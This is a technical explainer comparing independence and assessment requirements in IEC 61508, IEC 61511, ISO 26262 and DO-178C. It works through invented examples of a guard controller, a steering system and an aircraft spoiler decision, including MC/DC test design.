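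These minimums come from IEC's 1997 draft, which labels the two options HR1 and HR2. The current edition calls them X1 and X2 and has the tables at clause 8.2.18. The choice between them matters only in the two middle rows. According to the draft, X2 becomes more appropriate if the company lacks experience with similar designs, or if the system is more complex, the design or technology more novel, or the design features less standardised. Unless an industry standard settles the choice, the company has to document its reasons. If a system performs several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines the independence required by the SIL-based table.

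The draft leaves companies considerable freedom. It does not say how many of the factors have to be present, or how strongly, before X2 applies. It also allows a less independent assessor than the table recommends if the company records why. The assessors and the managers of the work they will assess approve the level of independence as part of the assessment plan.

The factors also concern the product's design and technology, not how engineers developed it, so a company that used an AI tool for the first time to write software for a familiar controller could argue that X1 still applies. That would be a narrow reading, since the draft says only that these factors "tend" to favour the stricter option.

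Sammarco and Fries simplified the table for mining, and their version marks both an independent department and a third party as highly recommended at SIL 3 without showing that these are alternatives. ISO 26262 adapts the idea of graded independence for cars, with its own scale for confirmation measures.

### A SIL 3 guard controller, from verifier to assessor

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) lists interlocking guards among the typical safety functions of machines. In an invented example, a company builds a cutting machine with a guard door and develops its own controller under IEC 61508. The controller must cut power to the blade when someone opens the door, and the company has assigned this function SIL 3.

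The software must cut the power within 20 milliseconds after either of two door switches opens. The company first picks a verifier. An engineer who has reviewed several guard controllers would be a good match, unlike one with the same degree who has spent ten years reviewing office software.

The programmer runs a static analysis tool, which Table A.3 lists as highly recommended at SIL 3, and it reports nothing. The verifier then inspects the code against the requirement and finds that the code waits for both switches to open, when either one should be enough. The programmer corrects the condition, and the verifier repeats the inspection and the tests and records the results. The verifier can belong to the programmer's team. During validation, another engineer opens the door of a complete machine and confirms that the power goes off in time.

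The tables rule out a lone independent person for the assessment. If the company has built similar controllers for years from standard parts, it can argue for X1 and use its head-office safety department, as long as that department took no part in the project. If this is its first design with a new processor and a wireless door switch, X2 is more appropriate, and the assessor has to come from a separately managed organisation. A firm of twelve people with one engineering department would need an outside assessor in both cases. If the controller also runs a SIL 1 function, the SIL 3 function still determines how independent the assessor must be.

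The assessor asks where the 20 milliseconds came from. The blade is half a metre behind the door and takes 0.4 seconds to stop after the power goes off. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second covers that distance in about 0.3 seconds, so it can reach the blade before the blade stops. The code correctly implements a wrong requirement. The assessor recommends rejection until the company moves the door further away or fits a lock that holds it shut until the blade has stopped.

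A company could also build such a machine under the simpler machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. In its 2019 guide, The 61508 Association notes that these standards do not explicitly require a functional safety assessment, though managers still need some equivalent review.

### The looser rule for process plants

IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 for refineries, chemical works and other process plants, also requires an assessment, but the assessment team must include only one or more senior, competent people who were not involved in the project's design team. Nunns calls this approach more relaxed because the requirement does not depend on the SIL or the consequences of failure. For a SIL 3 shutdown function in a refinery, a senior engineer from the designers' own department could therefore be independent enough, whereas IEC 61508 would require at least a separate department.

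One argument for the looser rule is that plant engineers mostly connect and configure certified devices, so less of the design is new. An engineer who knows the plant may also notice more problems than an outsider would. But certified devices do not prevent errors in the plant's own safety requirements, and a colleague from the same department may have the same manager as the designers and share their assumptions about the plant. IEC publishes both standards, and neither rule is based on a measurement of how many faults assessors find at each degree of independence.

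IEC 61511 is more specific about timing and describes five stages for assessments: after the hazard analysis and safety requirements, after design, after installation and validation, after some operating experience, and after a modification or before decommissioning. According to Lundteigen, the first two stages are optional, while the third, before start-up, and the fourth, during operation, are mandatory. The 61508 Association finds that operators often skip the first two stages and plan only the third before start-up. By then, an error in the requirements is already in the design and the installed equipment, and correcting it means redoing both.

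Nunns advises companies to decide at the start which of the two standards their assessments will follow. He acknowledges that the choice may simply depend on whether they have enough competent people in-house.

### What certification bodies add

IEC does not certify products, and clause 8 does not require a certificate. Intertek's *Functional Safety (FS) Certification* describes a certification process under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, that ends with validation of the manufacturer's claimed SIL. Certification bodies are clearly separate from the developers and have experience from many projects. Lundteigen notes that manufacturers often have a third party certify their development manuals so that they do not have to justify every method from scratch for each delivery.

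Firms that sell independent assessments also have an interest in how companies read the tables. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that an assessment arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may not be acceptable at SIL 3, and that many companies discover this late in a project. The warning is fair, but the article then offers Intertek's services as an independent organisation "for SIL 3 and above", although the table accepts a separate department for a SIL 3 design where X1 applies.

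A certificate is valid only for the uses and conditions the certifier examined. Nunns therefore wants assessors to check whether a project has stayed within the limits in the certificate and the product's safety manual and, if it has not, whether competent people analysed the risk.

Even with a certifier, much depends on the assessor's opinion. ABB acknowledges in a brochure on its own assessment method that assessments more often than not rest on subjective judgement, particularly in the early phases. Checklists help, but The 61508 Association warns that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas a project has not addressed at all, and that people working outside their experience are often unaware of what they do not know. An assessor who has never dealt with cutting machines might review every document for the guard controller without asking how long the blade takes to stop.

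## ISO 26262: reviews, confirmation measures and release for production

Under ISO 26262, engineers, usually from the project, verify each work product. Reviewers, auditors and assessors carry out the confirmation measures, which establish whether the project has applied the standard properly and achieved functional safety. IEC 61508's independence tables cover only assessors, whereas ISO 26262 also sets levels of independence for people who review individual documents.

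ISO's guideline to the first edition illustrates the difference with ASIL decomposition, in which engineers meet one strict requirement with two redundant parts, each with a lower ASIL. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. A verifier compares the resulting design with the technical safety concept. An assessor can check whether the engineers applied the decomposition rules correctly, and whether an analysis of shared causes of failure supports the claim that the parts are independent.

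### Verification of each work product

Clause 9 of Part 8 sets the general rules for verification, while the parts on concept, system, hardware and software state which work products need it. The project team first plans the verification, including the method, the criteria for passing and what to do if the work product fails. Writing the criteria down at this stage makes it harder to lower them after a poor test result. The team then specifies the details, such as a review checklist or a set of test cases, before carrying out the verification and reporting the result.

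Part 6 covers software. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, lists the software review reports that an assessor relies on. These reports cover the safety requirements, the interface with the hardware, the architecture and its safety analyses, the individual code units, their integration, and the qualification of existing components. The reviewers are typically project members other than the author.

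Software unit verification also has to show that the code contains no undesired functionality. Tests derived from the requirements are poor at this because they are written only for functions that the requirements specify. Someone has to read the code or analyse which parts the tests never reach.

The recommended methods depend on the ASIL. Omnex's training course *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019) reproduces the table of methods for verifying a system design under Part 4.

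| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Inspection | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| 1b. Walk-through | Highly recommended | Recommended | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| 2a. Simulation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| 2b. Prototypes and vehicle tests | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
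| 3. Analyses of the design | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Part 6 has the same shift from walk-through to inspection for software. The likely reason is that colleagues who follow the author's explanation in a walk-through may accept any misunderstanding behind it. Part 6 also lists formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets a formal specification, which it recommends at ASIL C and D but highly recommends at no level.

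Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), methods that share a number are alternatives, from which the team selects an appropriate combination. A method with its own number applies in addition to the others. At ASIL D, a team would therefore normally inspect and analyse the design, and use simulation, vehicle tests or both. It may also hold a walk-through, since a rating of "no recommendation" does not count against a method.

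These tables leave teams more choice than a strict reading suggests. For example, Part 6 lists graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy as alternative methods of handling software errors, numbered 1b and 1c. A team could choose another combination if it explained how this met the underlying requirement. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reads the table too strictly. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended method is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up some functions after a fault to preserve others, and the paper concludes that an ASIL D system would also require independent parallel redundancy.

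### What a project may leave out

Outside the method tables, most clauses contain requirements that apply at every ASIL unless they state otherwise. A clause that gives an ASIL in parentheses is only a recommendation at that level. Notes and examples are guidance.

A company that claims compliance can leave a requirement unmet in two ways. It can tailor its safety activities and show that the requirement does not apply, as when a supplier of software alone has no hardware to verify. Or it can explain why non-compliance is acceptable, and someone must then evaluate the explanation under Part 2. According to Omnex, a project must record any tailoring in its safety plan and explain why the remaining work is sufficient for functional safety, so an engineer cannot skip a review just because the deadline is close.

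The 2018 edition made it easier to justify omitting some methods. ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that teams previously had to apply every separately numbered method as recommended for the ASIL, or justify using others. Now a team that can justify meeting the requirement with only some of the methods need not explain each omission. This saves paperwork, but more depends on whoever evaluates that justification.

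A similar rule covers known safety problems, which the standard calls safety anomalies. According to Omnex, a project can close an anomaly only if it has resolved the problem and verified the solution, or has concluded that the problem does not pose an unreasonable risk. In both cases it has to document the reasons and have someone review them. Unresolved anomalies go to the people responsible for functional safety, such as the project manager.

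### Review, audit and assessment

A confirmation review examines one work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety plan. The reviewer compares it with the corresponding requirements of ISO 26262 and writes a report. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a Chinese engineering article about the 2018 edition, says that reviewers check whether the work product is correct, complete, consistent and adequate. The article also claims that they consider only whether engineers developed the safety measures in the design as the standard requires, not whether the measures are reasonable. That seems too narrow, since a reviewer can hardly call a safety concept adequate without considering whether its measures would work.

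In a functional safety audit, the auditor checks whether people followed the safety plan and the company's rules, whether the required work products exist and whether the reasons for any tailoring are sound. The audit report contains the findings and, where necessary, recommendations for improvement.

ZVEI suggests using auditors from the quality department who are also qualified in functional safety. IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, describes a company whose quality staff already audited software development. The functional safety audit also had to cover system and hardware development, so the company added the three confirmation measures to its existing audit and then had four kinds of independent check. IPA notes that the standard does not assign this work to a particular department, so a sufficiently independent engineering department could also do it.

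Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Guideline*, from an open-source project for car software, allows an auditor to appoint assistants who are less independent of the developers than the auditor is. The auditor must appraise their contributions and remains responsible for an unbiased opinion. This is a sensible way to involve people who know the product, as long as the assistants do not decide what the auditor sees.

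A functional safety assessment is the broadest of the three measures. It covers the work products in the safety plan, the processes, and whether the safety measures are appropriate and effective. Assessors consider the results of the confirmation reviews, the audits and any earlier assessments. For a simple project, a company can combine all three measures. ZVEI stresses that assessors should judge whether a project has achieved the objectives of each clause, and that meeting the individual requirements only indicates that it has.

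If the assessor recommends rejection, the project has to start corrective action and repeat the assessment. 42HOW says assessment planning should begin no later than system-level development, and the assessor should work step by step as the product develops. Early involvement makes mistakes cheaper to correct, but an assessor who gives a lot of design advice may end up judging their own ideas.

### The independence grades

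Omnex and 42HOW give matching definitions of the four grades in Part 2.

| Grade | Status of the measure | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended | A different person from the one who made the work product |
| I1 | Required | A different person from the one who made the work product |
| I2 | Required | Someone from a different team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
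| I3 | Required | Someone from a different department or organisation, independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

I0 and I1 demand the same independence and differ only in whether the measure is required. I3 does not require an outside company.

Table 1 of Part 2 assigns a grade to each confirmation measure, generally based on the highest ASIL among the system's safety goals. The values below follow Omnex's copy of the 2018 table, except in the ASIL A column, where one value is corrected and two are left open. QM (quality management) means the hazard is minor enough for ordinary quality management to suffice.

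| Subject of the measure | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Safety plan | None | Uncertain | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Safety analyses, including dependent failures | None | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Safety case | None | Uncertain | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | None | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |
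| Functional safety assessment | None | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The last row of the table above matches ISO's guideline to the first edition, under which projects need an assessment at ASIL C and D and may omit it at ASIL B. At ASIL A, the guideline makes no recommendation for or against an assessment, but it says the hazard analysis and safety analyses must still be reviewed. Omnex prints I0 for the safety analyses at ASIL A, which would make their review optional, so the table has I1, the lowest grade that makes it compulsory.

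Omnex's values for the functional and technical safety concepts, the integration and test strategy, and the safety validation specification are less reliable. They look like first-edition values printed next to the 2018 names. For example, Omnex lists I0 for the validation specification at ASIL B, although the guideline lists the validation plan as needing review at that level. Omnex's ASIL A values for the safety plan and safety case may be out of date for the same reason. A project should take all these values from the standard itself. Appointing I3 reviewers throughout would also be safe, because anyone who meets I3 also meets the lower grades.

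ASIL decomposition does not reduce the independence required. Engineers may develop a part marked ASIL B(D) under the rules for ASIL B, but its confirmation measures must meet the rules for ASIL D.

### Why the hazard analysis always needs I3

The hazard analysis determines every ASIL in the project. Each safety goal takes the ASIL of its hazardous event, and each lower requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals or requirements it comes from. If the reviewer's independence also depended on the ASIL, a team that rated a hazard too low would also reduce the independence of the review that could reveal the mistake.

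If a steering system could turn the wheels by itself at motorway speed, engineers would normally give that hazard the highest ratings for severity, exposure and difficulty of control (S3, E4 and C3), which together make ASIL D. A team that assumes most drivers could hold the wheel may choose C2 and get ASIL C. If it also treats fast driving as occasional (E3), the result is ASIL B. These two modest changes would make the functional safety assessment optional, and later verifiers could find every document consistent with the wrong ASIL.

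According to Omnex, the confirmation reviewer of a hazard analysis has to check whether the ASILs and QM ratings are correct and review the safety goals. Under Part 2, the project also validates its assumptions about human behaviour, for instance by testing whether drivers can hold the wheel. This second check is useful but late, because the steering system already exists by then.

The impact analysis needs I3 for a similar reason. The team uses this analysis to decide whether it has a new system, a modified one or an existing one in a new environment, and which safety activities the change requires. A team that wrongly classified a new motor controller as a minor modification could skip much of the work that would have exposed the error.

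### Competence, safety culture and the safety manager

Companies must maintain a system for managing competence. Omnex mentions training in safety methods, the standard and the company's own rules, and previous experience of the product and its environment. As under IEC 61508, companies have a lot of discretion. ZVEI reports that no qualification scheme exists for ISO 26262 assessors, and that carmakers neither require nor expect assessment firms to be accredited. The industry relies on assessors' experience and reputation instead.

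Competence is harder to ensure in open-source development. Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Safety Plan* lets anyone contribute and calls the contributor's competence in safety development "irrelevant", because only approved developers, called committers, can merge code. This is reasonable if the committers can recognise an unsafe contribution. The project intends to select committers with safety experience, but its *Safety Management Guideline* exempts them from the competence check that applies to other roles. The same reasoning could admit code from an AI tool, and the person who merges it would likewise need to recognise whether it is unsafe.

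Competent people also need to be able to report bad news. Part 2 requires companies to create and maintain a safety culture. This requirement is partly vague, but Omnex lists a few concrete duties: companies must provide enough resources, learn from earlier products and give the people responsible for safety enough authority to do their jobs. An annex gives examples for evaluating a safety culture, and Eclipse S-CORE plans to use them as a questionnaire after finishing each feature. The questionnaire can start a useful discussion, but people who fear blame have a reason to give favourable answers.

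The project manager is responsible for ensuring that the safety activities take place and that the project complies with the standard and has a competent safety manager. The safety manager plans and coordinates the activities and tracks progress against the safety plan, which states each activity's objective, responsible person, resources, timing and resulting work product. One person may hold both roles. This may suit a small project, but it makes the same person responsible for the schedule and for the safety work that might delay it. The safety manager also plans the functional safety assessment, but someone else has to carry it out.

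### Dividing the work between carmaker and supplier

When several companies develop a system, the customer and each supplier of a safety-related part appoint their own safety managers and divide the reviews among themselves in the development interface agreement. ISO's guideline describes one arrangement in which suppliers evaluate their own processes, work products and safety measures, including whether those measures could create new hazards. For example, a monitor that switches off the power steering after a false alarm could surprise a driver halfway through a bend.

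An assessment at a supplier's premises can only be partial, because functional safety depends on the complete system in the vehicle. The carmaker therefore appoints the assessor for the full system and can use the suppliers' reports as evidence. If a supplier is responsible for the whole system, including its integration into the vehicle, that supplier appoints the assessor instead.

A supplier's assessment is based on the highest ASIL that its own parts inherit. ISO's guideline gives the example of a system with one ASIL D safety goal and one ASIL A safety goal. If a supplier's parts serve only the ASIL A goal, an assessment at its premises is neither required nor recommended, although the carmaker still has the whole system assessed at ASIL D.

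This saves the supplier work, but the carmaker has to be sure that the supplier's parts cannot disturb parts with stricter safety requirements. According to ZVEI, when software with different ASILs shares a processor, one program may overwrite another's memory, use up its processing time or corrupt the data it receives.

Some suppliers develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into, so they have to base its requirements on assumptions about how it will be used. These assumptions must be validated when the part goes into an actual system. For example, a steering controller designed for small cars may be unsuitable for a heavy van even if its supplier reviewed it perfectly.

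### Who may review an ASIL D steering function

In an invented example, a carmaker orders an electric power steering system from a supplier. One safety goal, rated ASIL D, is that the motor must not steer the car against the driver's intention. The carmaker writes the hazard analysis, and the supplier develops the system and its software. The supplier has a steering department, a safety department and a quality department, each with its own management, resources and release authority. The safety manager works in the steering department and writes the safety plan and safety case.

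| Work product or activity | Who may verify it | Who may carry out the confirmation measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A chassis engineer at the carmaker other than the author | The carmaker's safety department |
| Safety plan | Not applicable | The supplier's safety department |
| Functional and technical safety concepts | A systems engineer other than the author | The supplier's safety department |
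| Software requirements, design and code | A software engineer other than the author | No separate confirmation review |
| Safety analyses | A systems engineer other than the author | The supplier's safety department |
| Integration and test strategy; validation specification | A test engineer other than the author | The supplier's safety department |
| Safety case | Not applicable | The supplier's safety department |
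| Development process | Not applicable | The supplier's quality department, as auditor |
| Complete steering system | Not applicable | An assessor whom the carmaker appoints from an independent department or outside firm |

The strictest independence rules apply to confirmation reviews. ZVEI's list of these reviews for software covers the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case, but not the code. A colleague from the programmer's own team may therefore be the only other person who reads the code of an ASIL D function line by line, although the assessor will look at the review report.

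If the safety manager came from the safety department, that department would be responsible for the safety plan and safety case, so none of its staff could review them at I3. The supplier would then have to use its quality department or an outside firm, and find someone there who understands steering.

Suppose the engineers divide the ASIL D requirement between a main controller and a monitor, each marked ASIL B(D). Both limit the motor's force according to the car's speed, because parking takes much more force than motorway driving. A software engineer inspects the monitor's code and finds that it keeps using the last known speed if the speed signal disappears. The requirement was to assume a high speed, so the programmer corrects the code.

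Both parts get the speed from the same sensor. The inspection does not reveal this as a problem, because the technical safety concept specifies it, but the safety department notices it when reviewing the analysis of dependent failures. If the sensor reports 5 km/h on a motorway, both parts will allow the full force for parking. The two parts are not sufficiently independent, so the engineers give the monitor a second source for the speed.

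The team could also propose a walk-through of the system design instead of an inspection. At ASIL D, inspection is highly recommended and a walk-through has no recommendation, so the team would have to explain why a walk-through was enough. Lack of time would not be an adequate reason, but a detailed simulation and an independent analysis of the same design might be.

### The signed release

The first edition treated release for production as a step in system development. The 2018 edition moved it to Part 2, clause 6.4.13, with the other management duties. According to Omnex, the safety case and the applicable confirmation reports must be available before release, and the company may approve the release only if it has enough evidence to be confident in functional safety.

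The release document contains the name and signature of the person responsible, the date, and the version and configuration of the product. The company must also record a baseline, or fixed reference version, of the hardware and the embedded software, including its calibration data. In the steering example, these data would include the limits on the motor's force. If an engineer changed one of these limits after the document was signed, the product would differ from the one the assessor examined.

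None of the release rules that Omnex lists requires the signatory to be independent of the project, so the manager responsible for the launch date could sign. Omnex's wording on conditional acceptance is also weak, since it says the project "should" carry out the corrective actions afterwards. But a manager who signed with conditions still open would have to explain why the evidence was already sufficient.

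ISO 26262 does not provide for certification by an outside body, so the company relies on its safety case to defend the release. ZVEI explains that under German product liability law, carmakers must pay for damage if they cannot prove that they developed the product according to the state of the art. It describes full compliance with ISO 26262 as the usual minimum for meeting that standard, but not as proof that a product is safe. Individuals can also be culpable in cases of gross negligence or intent.

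## DO-178C: verification objectives, independence and certification

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker signs its own release for production, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince an aviation authority. DO-178C sets out the software evidence that the authority will expect. Ten tables in Annex A list the objectives, such as "Source Code complies with low-level requirements".

*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a consultant's guide to the current edition, explains that the activities the standard describes for meeting each objective are only proposals. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, still calls for the company applying for approval to satisfy every objective for its software level. Satisfying them may not be enough, because DO-178C warns against treating its tables of objectives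 as checklists that cover everything compliance involves, according to *Beyond Tradition* (2023).

### Reviews and analyses, from requirements to code

*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) distinguishes objectives that concern the quality of a work product from those that concern its agreement with the work product it came from. An invented example shows both. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after touchdown, putting more weight on the wheels so that the brakes work better. The system requirement is that they deploy on landing and never in flight. The high-level software requirement is to deploy them if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear carries weight or wheel speed exceeds 70 knots.

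Engineers first verify the high-level requirements against seven objectives. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, be traceable to them, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, follow the project's standards and contain accurate algorithms. A reviewer would reject the condition "when the wheels are turning fast" because nobody could test it. The objective on algorithms covers their behaviour at discontinuities, such as the 70-knot threshold. The spoilers should not switch back and forth if the measured speed fluctuates between 69 and 71 knots.

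*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) shows one project's record of these seven objectives in a tracking tool, with each marked "Fulfilled" at 100%. The percentage appears to measure how many of the placeholders for evidence the team has filled. It can reveal a missing review report, but not how carefully anyone read the requirements.

The team then writes a software architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. The same seven kinds of check apply to the low-level requirements. Five more objectives apply to the architecture, and one more applies to partitioning, which keeps one program from interfering with another on the same computer.

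Designers often add details that go beyond the higher-level requirements. For example, they may decide to accept the weight signal only after three consecutive readings, so that electrical noise cannot deploy the spoilers. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement. Waiting for three readings also delays the spoilers slightly on every landing, and a software engineer may not know whether that matters on a short, wet runway. The team must therefore pass derived requirements, with the reasons for them, to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

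Reviewers check that the source code complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture, follows the coding standard, and is verifiable, traceable, accurate and consistent. Pothon notes that DO-178C still lists worst-case execution time under accuracy, a legacy of when engineers wrote much of the code in assembly language. Today the compiler and the processor affect timing so much that engineers often have to measure it by running the program, not just read the code.

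The last objectives before testing cover the integrated program and any separate file of settings, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item file. If the 70-knot threshold is in such a file, someone must verify the value as well as the code that reads it.

### Tests and structural coverage

DO-178C requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. Some tests use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a wheel speed of 900 knots. Pothon stresses that robustness tests must also come from requirements, so someone must specify what the software should do with an impossible speed. The tests must show that the program complies with the high-level and low-level requirements, is robust with respect to both, and works on the target computer.

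Engineers then check the verification itself, including whether the test procedures and results are correct, whether any discrepancies have been explained, and whether the tests cover every requirement. They also use structural coverage analysis to see which parts of the code the tests reached.

Suppose the tests never reach one branch of the spoiler code. If the team forgot a test, it adds one based on the requirement. If the code does something that no requirement mentions, the team has to add a requirement or remove the code. If the branch is deactivated code, which is there on purpose but belongs to another version of the aircraft, the team has to show that nothing can activate it by accident. Writing a test just to run the branch would improve the coverage figure without showing why the branch exists.

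The required coverage rises with the software level. Level C requires statement coverage, in which the tests run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can independently change the outcome of its decision.

At Level C and above, engineers also check how thoroughly the tests exercised the data and control links between components. At Level A, they must also verify any code that the compiler or another build tool added and that can't be traced to the source, since it could contain a branch that reviewers of the source haven't seen.

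### MC/DC on the spoiler decision

The spoiler decision has three conditions:

armed AND (weight on gear OR wheel speed above 70 knots)

If the code contains only this decision and the deployment command it controls, a single test in which the spoilers deploy runs every statement. Decision coverage needs a second test in which they stay down. An engineer could achieve it by making all three conditions true in one test and disarming the spoilers in the other. But if the programmer had typed AND instead of OR, both tests would still pass, and the spoilers would fail to deploy on a landing where the wheels were spinning but the gear did not yet carry enough weight.

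Four tests can achieve MC/DC for the correct expression:

| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Speed above 70 knots | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Deploy |
| 2 | False | True | False | Stay down |
| 3 | True | False | False | Stay down |
| 4 | True | False | True | Deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so they show the effect of arming. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for weight, and tests 3 and 4 for wheel speed. The faulty program would fail tests 1 and 4. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

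Engineers measure MC/DC on the code they have, so it can miss a condition that the programmer left out. If the programmer forgot the wheel speed, the decision would contain only two conditions. Tests 1, 2 and 3 would all pass and give full MC/DC. Someone would notice the mistake only by checking that the tests cover the wheel-speed part of the requirement, or by comparing the code with the requirement.

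The current edition also accepts masking MC/DC, a variant in which other conditions may change between two tests if they cannot explain the change in the result. For example, an engineer could compare test 1 with a test in which the spoilers are disarmed, the gear carries no weight and the wheels are turning fast. The part in brackets is true in both tests, so only arming can explain the difference. This helps when two conditions share a variable and cannot be changed independently. Pothon remarks that people have discussed the exact meaning of MC/DC much more than how well it detects errors.

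### Counting the objectives

In total, DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A (catastrophic failure conditions), 69 for Level B (hazardous), 62 for Level C (major), 26 for Level D (minor) and none for Level E.

The breakdown below takes the wording of most objectives from AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives*, a tool vendor's guide, and most of the differences between levels from Holloway and Graydon's *Explicate ’78* (2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pothon describes which development objectives no longer apply at Level D.

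| Annex A table | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 Planning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| A-2 Development | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| A-3 Verification of high-level requirements | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| A-4 Verification of design | 13 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| A-5 Verification of code and integration | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A-6 Testing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A-7 Verification of verification results | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
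| A-8 Configuration management | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A-9 Quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A-10 Certification liaison | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 |

The step from Level D to Level C is by far the largest. At Level D, no objective requires a review of the source code or the low-level requirements, and the company need not submit them as evidence. Pothon explains that this makes it easier to use commercial software whose vendor keeps the source secret. He also notes that the company must still be able to regenerate the program from its archive, which is difficult without the source code.

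Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, MC/DC and the verification of added code. They differ much more in how many objectives must be met "with independence", though published counts disagree. A common count is 30, 18, 5 and 2 such objectives for Levels A, B, C and D, whereas Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, counts 33, 21, 8 and 5.

The Level B figure is the easiest to rebuild, because Holloway and Graydon list its 13 verification objectives that need independence:

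- The high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and have accurate algorithms (three objectives).
- The low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements, are accurate and consistent, and have accurate algorithms (three objectives).
- The source code complies with the low-level requirements, and so does the executable program (two objectives).
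- The parameter data file is correct and complete, and its verification is complete (two objectives).
- The tests achieve statement coverage, decision coverage, and coverage of data and control coupling (three objectives).

The five quality assurance objectives also need independence, which brings the Level B total to 18. At Level C, only those five need it, and at Level D only two of them do. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) is consistent with this, as it lists the compliance of low-level requirements as needing independence at Levels A and B but not at C. The commonly cited total for Level A is 30, of which 25 are verification objectives. That is 12 more verification objectives than at Level B, and the additions include MC/DC and the correctness of the test procedures.

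| Objectives with independence | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 25 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Rapita's count | 33 | 21 | 8 | 5 |

Rapita's count is three higher at every level, probably because it includes the certification liaison objectives. Certification liaison is the only table with exactly three objectives at every level. Those objectives concern communication with the certification authority, and *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another tool vendor, LDRA, does not list that table among those that require independence. The lower count is therefore very likely correct.

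The zero at Level C matters more in practice than the dispute over three objectives, because DO-178C allows the programmer of a Level C function to review its code as well. Many companies have stricter rules, but an applicant can meet the objectives without them.

### What counts as independence

The glossary defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer performs it. The definition also allows a tool to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity. For quality assurance, independence includes the authority to ensure corrective action, so an auditor who can only report problems does not meet the definition.

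Verifiers can belong to the programmer's own team and have the same manager. According to LDRA's summary of DO-248C, the official supporting document, they don't need to be in a different reporting structure or company. So even for the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires no more separation between people than grade I1 in ISO 26262.

Where the low-level tests need independence, someone other than the programmer has to develop them, so that one misreading does not affect both the code and its tests. The programmer may still write tests from the high-level requirements, because developing those requirements is usually more collaborative. Collaboration is a limited safeguard, since a programmer who took part can still misremember what was decided.

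LDRA, which sells tools that check code against coding standards, concludes that a properly qualified tool can provide independence without a second person. This is reasonable for a narrow check, such as whether the code follows the coding standard. Checking coding rules is not equivalent to comparing the code with what the requirement means, so a claim of equivalence has to be about a particular activity. DO-330 covers how to qualify the tool, and the definition of independence leaves open whether an AI reviewer could ever count as equivalent.

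### How the objectives are supposed to make software safe

DO-178C contains no explicit argument that meeting its objectives makes software safe. In Explicate '78, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's implicit argument. They used its own words where possible and did not guess at reasons it leaves out. FAA staff, including a former chief scientist for software, reviewed the result.

In outline, the main argument has four steps:

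1. A separate safety process has given the software a set of system requirements that are sufficient for safety, and it also examines any derived requirements.
2. The high-level software requirements correctly refine those system requirements.
3. The executable program satisfies the high-level requirements.
4. Therefore the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

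The argument works only if the first step holds, because correct software can still implement a dangerous requirement. DO-178C assumes that step without checking it. Holloway and Graydon suggest that some critics of the standard seem unaware of this division of labour. The division answers the complaint that DO-178C neglects safety, but it also means that nobody can judge a system's safety from its DO-178C evidence alone.

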